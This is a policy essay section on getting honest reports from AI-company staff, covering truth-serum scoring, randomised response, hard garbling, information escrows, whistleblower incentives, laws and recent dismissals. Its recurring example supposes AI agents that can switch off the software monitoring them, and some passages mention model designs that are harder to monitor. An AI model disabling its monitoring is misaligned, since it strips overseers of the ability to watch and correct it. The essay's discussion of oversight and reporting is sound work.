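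In *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2012), Jens Witkowski and David Parkes showed how to reward honest answers to yes-or-no questions when the answers cannot be checked. The regulator takes one colleague's prediction of how many people will say "yes" and moves it up if the employee says "yes" or down if she says "no". It then scores the employee on how well the adjusted prediction matches a third person's answer. With three or more respondents, honesty is each person's best strategy if she expects the others to be honest.

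Colleagues can easily agree to answer dishonestly. If all of them say "no" and predict that everyone else will, they all score zero under Prelec's formula. With honest answers, the engineers in the earlier example would average only about 0.06 points each, not counting their predictions. When α is 1, the scores always add up to zero, so the engineers as a group would lose nothing by denying the danger.

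Employees may be able to coordinate their answers without an explicit agreement. Trout would bar respondents from surveying one another shortly before the official survey, because the method depends on people predicting others' answers from their own private knowledge. But employees who share an office and a message board already know much of what their colleagues think. A heading that shows what the company doesn't expect to see gives them one more way to coordinate.

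A shared mistake is harder still to detect. If a company's culture has convinced everyone that its monitoring works, they will all honestly say so and predict that the others will too. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. This is one reason METR doubts that staff can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It is also unclear what Anthropic meant when it reported a fourfold gain, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out. If respondents understand a question differently, their average answer can be meaningless even when everyone is honest. Surveying several companies would help detect a mistaken belief peculiar to one of them, but not one shared by the whole industry.

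The score also has to outweigh whatever else an employee stands to lose by answering honestly. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of her company's shares and expects that saying "yes" would reduce their value by 0.5%, or $10,000. Each point would have to be worth about $34,000 to make honesty worthwhile in the earlier example. If only 10% of her colleagues then turned out to agree with her, she would owe about $28,000 for answering honestly. Few employees would accept such terms, and a donation to charity would not change their minds. It is probably cheaper to reduce what the engineer loses by saying "yes", for example by making sure nobody at the company can tell who said it.

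## Protecting staff who report a risk

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's AI agents can switch off the software that monitors them, although the company has told the regulator that the monitoring works. The regulator may never find out unless she reports it, but she could lose her job for doing so. Her decision depends on how likely managers are to identify her, how much retaliation would harm her, how likely her report is to change anything, and how disloyal she would feel to her colleagues.

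### When speaking up is worth it

Let c be the chance that a report gets the flaw fixed and B what fixing it is worth to her. Let i be the chance that managers identify and punish her, R what the punishment would cost her, and K the cost of feeling disloyal. She reports if

c × B > i × R + K

Suppose an employee would give up $400,000 to see a safety flaw fixed, and reporting it has a 25% chance of getting it fixed. If she reports it, there is a 30% chance that managers will identify and punish her, which would cost her $1 million in pay and shares. She would also feel disloyal, which she counts as a $20,000 loss.

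| What changes | Expected benefit of reporting | Expected cost | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $320,000 | No |
| Chance of punishment falls to 5% | $100,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| A court would restore 80% of what she lost | $100,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Chance of getting the flaw fixed rises to 75% | $300,000 | $320,000 | No |

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

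The likelihood of retaliation is harder to estimate. The CFA Institute cites a 2011 survey of American workers in which 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said they had suffered retaliation. Among those who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. These figures rely on workers' own accounts, and the people who reported were probably the ones who felt safest, so the risk to those who stayed silent may have been higher than 22%.

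### Why a regulator should not react to every report

A regulator can make reports more effective by acting on all of them, but this may also make retaliation more likely. If it investigates a company only after someone complains, managers can infer from an investigation that someone did. In a small team, they may have only one or two suspects.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model a manager who can threaten to punish an engineer if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator investigates after every report and never otherwise, the engineer can avoid any punishment by staying silent. There is then no investigation, so the manager never has to carry out the threat and loses nothing by making it.

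Now suppose the regulator investigates 90% of companies where someone has reported a concern and a random 50% of the others. Reporting raises the engineer's chance of punishment by 40 percentage points instead of 100, so the manager has to threaten a punishment two and a half times as severe to deter her equally. To keep the threat credible, he also has to punish her half the time when she has said nothing, and he could lose a good engineer by doing so. If staff report concerns at one company in ten, only one investigation in six will follow a report.

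The drawback of hiding whether someone has complained is that the regulator ignores a tenth of the reports and investigates many companies that nobody has complained about. But if the regulator reacted to every report, staff might not report at all. Random investigations also deter false claims by developers, as random audits do. Evaluators who work permanently inside a company would protect staff in a similar way, since managers could not treat their questions as a sign that someone had complained.

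### Hiding true answers among false ones

A regulator that surveys staff can protect them by making each answer an unreliable guide to whether that person has a concern. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method for this called randomised response. Out of the interviewer's sight, each respondent spins a pointer that selects either "I have a concern" or "I have no concern", and then says only whether the selected statement is true.

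Suppose the pointer selects "I have a concern" 70% of the time, and 10% of staff have one. If everyone follows the instructions, 34% will answer "true". The regulator knows that 30% would answer "true" if nobody had a concern and 70% if everybody did, so it can calculate the share of staff with a concern as (0.34 − 0.30)/0.40, or 10%.

The weakness of randomised response is that respondents can ignore the pointer. People with a concern answer "true" more often, so "true" is the more suspicious answer. Staff who fear their managers can therefore say "false" whatever the pointer shows, just as they could say "no" to a direct question. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that randomised response is strategically equivalent to asking directly, so in theory it should not produce more honest answers.

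In hard garbling, staff answer a direct question, and software, rather than the respondent, changes a random share of the "no concern" answers to "concern". It never changes a "concern" answer. If 10% of staff have a concern and the software changes 20% of the "no concern" answers, it records 28% of staff as concerned (the real 10%, plus a fifth of the other 90%). Each recorded concern has a 36% chance of being real, so a manager who obtains the results cannot be sure who reported one.

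The regulator can still recover the true share by subtracting the flips:

(0.28 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.10

The protection makes the estimate less precise. The last two columns of the table give the standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the truth, assuming the respondents are a random sample of a large workforce.

| "No concern" answers flipped | Chance that a recorded concern is real | Standard error with 100 staff | Standard error with 16 staff |
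|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3 points | 8 points |
| 10% | 53% | 4 points | 11 points |
| 20% | 36% | 6 points | 14 points |
| 50% | 18% | 10 points | 25 points |

Hard garbling needs groups larger than the 16 respondents in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6. With that few, the regulator could not reliably tell a company where nobody is worried from one where a quarter of the staff are. Hard garbling also measures only how common a concern is, not what it is about. If one engineer in 1,000 knows that agents can switch off the monitoring, the software will hide her answer among about 200 false ones, and the regulator will learn nothing from it.

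### What happened when researchers tried garbling

Chassang and Zehnder tested these methods in laboratory games where people had reason to fear retaliation for reporting. Hard garbling produced better information than direct questions, as the theory predicts. Randomised response worked better than the theory predicts, apparently because some players did not see how to exploit it. But in further experiments, described in a 2019 version of the paper, behaviour moved towards the theory's predictions once players could learn from other people's results. An employer that runs the same survey every year gives its staff a similar chance to learn.

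The best evidence from a real workplace comes from a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hard garbling would help workers there report harassment by their direct supervisors. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone and randomly chose which method to use with each. The right-hand column below applies the increases they found to the rates under direct questioning.

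| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Reported with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | About 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | About 7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | About 14% |

The researchers also had some interviewers build rapport first and others stop recording which team a worker belonged to, but neither change increased reports overall. Without team names, the researchers could not work out how harassment varied between teams. Frightened staff may therefore care less about a promise of anonymity than about a record that cannot be used to prove anything against them.

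Nobody knows the true rates of harassment in the factory, so some of the extra reports could be false. Making complaints untraceable also protects workers who lie because of a grudge, and some players in the laboratory games did make false accusations. Still, workers were already more willing to report threats, and those reports rose much less than reports of physical and sexual harassment, as one would expect if fear had been holding people back.

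A worker who reports harassment knows whether her supervisor hit her, while an engineer at an AI company may only suspect that a model is dangerous. Garbling can make the engineer willing to share that suspicion, but the regulator still has to find out whether it is right.

### Waiting for a second report

An information escrow protects people who would speak up if they knew they were not alone. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes a system in which a person gives a complaint to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if someone else makes a matching one. If nobody does, the accused never hears of it. This removes the disadvantage of going first, when the accuser has no support and the accused can concentrate on discrediting one person.

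Suppose five engineers know about the monitoring flaw, and each decides independently whether to report it. Each has a 5% chance of reporting it openly and a 30% chance of placing a report in an escrow that releases reports only after receiving two. The regulator has a 23% chance of hearing about the flaw without the escrow and a 47% chance with it. If only two engineers know, the chances are about 10% without the escrow and 9% with it. If only one knows, the escrow never releases the report.

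The Bangladesh study gives a reason to worry about the last case. Boudreau and colleagues found that victims were often isolated in their teams, so many would have had nobody to match with. Likewise, only one person may know about a dangerous flaw in an AI model, at least at first.

People who want to hide something can also exploit a requirement that reports match. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model witnesses who may face retaliation. In their model, when a court combines several accusations to decide whether someone is guilty of at least one crime, and the punishment is severe, offenders act so that one witness's evidence makes another's less likely. A real victim then has reason to expect no support, and reports can become almost worthless as evidence. A manager who knew that the regulator needed two reports could similarly make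 sure that only one engineer saw each alarming result.

An escrow for AI risks would need to be able to pass on a report without a match. The engineer could ask the intermediary to do this immediately if the company announced a release date, or otherwise after three months. The intermediary would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise that two people had described the same flaw in different words.

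### Why people report

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examines reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of them, more than auditors (14%) or the federal securities regulator (6%).

Money appears to be one reason employees report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. In the version of the study published in 2010, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in industries without such rewards. The rewards did not seem to increase frivolous lawsuits. Dyck and colleagues found little sign that speaking up improved employees' reputations.

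Rewards can also backfire. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 American employees how they would respond to misconduct under different laws. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a duty to report it could motivate them as much as money did, and offering a reward sometimes made them less willing to report. Unlike the study by Dyck and colleagues, this survey measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Still, many safety researchers chose their work for moral reasons, and they might resent a law that treated them as if they were reporting for the money.

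A reward would also have to be large. In the earlier example, the engineer's expected cost exceeds her expected benefit by $220,000. If she has a 25% chance of collecting a reward, the reward must exceed $880,000 to change her mind. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive at most 30% of the penalties collected. At that rate, a report that led to California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would earn her $300,000.

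Reducing what whistleblowers lose may be a better approach. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety in American states that increased their unemployment benefits, presumably because losing their jobs would cost them less. Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an AI researcher with $1 million in shares, but a rule that stopped companies from cancelling those shares might similarly encourage reporting.

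### What the law offers AI staff

Traditional whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Laws have since changed, but protection still depends on where someone works and what they report.

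| Place | Who has protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| New York, general labour law | Employees and former employees | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
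| European Union | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU laws |
| United Kingdom | Workers | Crimes, other legal breaches, or dangers to health and safety, when disclosure is in the public interest |
| United States, pending federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger |

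California's SB 53 comes closest to meeting the complaint in the open letter, because it protects reports of dangers that are not illegal. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the law protects only employees in certain jobs, so an ordinary engineer who comes across a danger may not qualify. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

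Kwon and Casper point out that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, has asked workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to use her office's confidential portal, according to Mondaq. The portal makes reporting easier, but a worker whose employer finds out has to rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

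The European Union's general whistleblowing law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has its own channel for reports. If a worker is penalized after making a report, the report is presumed to be the reason. The law helps less when a model is dangerous but its developer has broken no rules.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill many of these gaps in the United States, though it offers no rewards. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*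 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats, who will then control both houses, have promised more oversight of AI companies. They have not yet settled how they will approach AI legislation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company was looking for the source of a leak about the internal design of its models. Its security staff had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them used disappearing messages on Signal, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

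OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that its investigation had found more than the researchers had made public. It declined to give details because it usually keeps employment matters private.

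The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. All three had pressed for more cooperation on safety and warned that new designs could make models harder to monitor. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, though she had asked it to remove that access. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, and that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

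Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right, because a company could have issued the same statement whether it had found a real leak or wanted to silence its critics. Sayidali and colleagues describe the same difficulty in an earlier case. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the allegation.

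Colleagues have to decide whether to speak up without knowing why OpenAI fired the three. An engineer who thinks there is even a fair chance that it was for their views will raise her own estimates of i and R. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but his account is plausible, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. They will not be reassured by the rule OpenAI adopted in November, which limits how staff it has not approved can talk to Apollo.

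A company with good grounds for a dismissal could limit this damage by giving the employee written reasons and letting an independent reviewer see the evidence. The reviewer could then say, without revealing secrets, whether the evidence supported the reasons. This review would help an honest company more than a dishonest one, so a regulator should be more suspicious of a company that refused it.

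### A promise never to criticise

A contract can deter staff even if no court would enforce it. In October 2026, Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had just left Google DeepMind, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it forbade him for life from criticising the company and made no exception for legally protected disclosures. Some current employees in Britain then found the same clause in their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

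British law voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, so the clause could not lawfully prevent someone from reporting a danger to health and safety. But an employee would have to know this and be confident that a court would agree her concern qualified. One employee thought that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was to intimidate people.

On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November, Google said it had removed the lifelong restriction from contracts for new staff. It did not say whether it would change existing contracts, so the people who already know most about its models have only the company's word that it won't enforce the clause. Amending those contracts would cost Google little and give these staff much more certainty.

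### What protection can cost

If staff can report concerns more safely, some of the extra reports will be wrong. How much this matters depends on what the regulator does with them. Under the inspection costs assumed earlier, a report is worth investigating if it has more than a 2% chance of being right. Refusing a model requires stronger evidence, because refusing a safe one does the public a third as much harm as refusing a dangerous one prevents. The regulator should therefore refuse a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is above 25%. It can investigate a weak report as long as it bases the final decision on what it finds.

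A more serious objection is that staff might leak sensitive information. A description of how to switch off a company's monitoring would be as useful to a hostile government as to a regulator, and a rival would like to see the company's model designs. Developers have good reason to control what staff send to outsiders, but they don't need to forbid contact. Anthropic has told staff that they should share information with METR's embedded evaluators, apart from listed categories such as model designs. An employee can follow a rule like that without guessing what might get her fired. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules of this kind.

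However, the excluded categories can include information about a danger, for example if the new design makes a model hard to monitor. Staff need somewhere to report those concerns too. A public body could receive them through a secure channel, handled by a few technically qualified officials who have security clearance and face prosecution if they leak. Employees would then have less reason to go to the press, where a secret is hardest to contain.

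Protection can also damage trust inside the company. Engineers may stop discussing doubts openly if any colleague might pass a half-formed worry to a regulator, and managers may share alarming results with fewer people. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. Large rewards would make the problem worse, since an employee paid a share of the fine has a reason to let a small fault grow instead of mentioning it to someone who could fix it. A regulator could reduce that temptation by paying the same reward to employees who raised the problem internally first, provided they could do so without losing their jobs.
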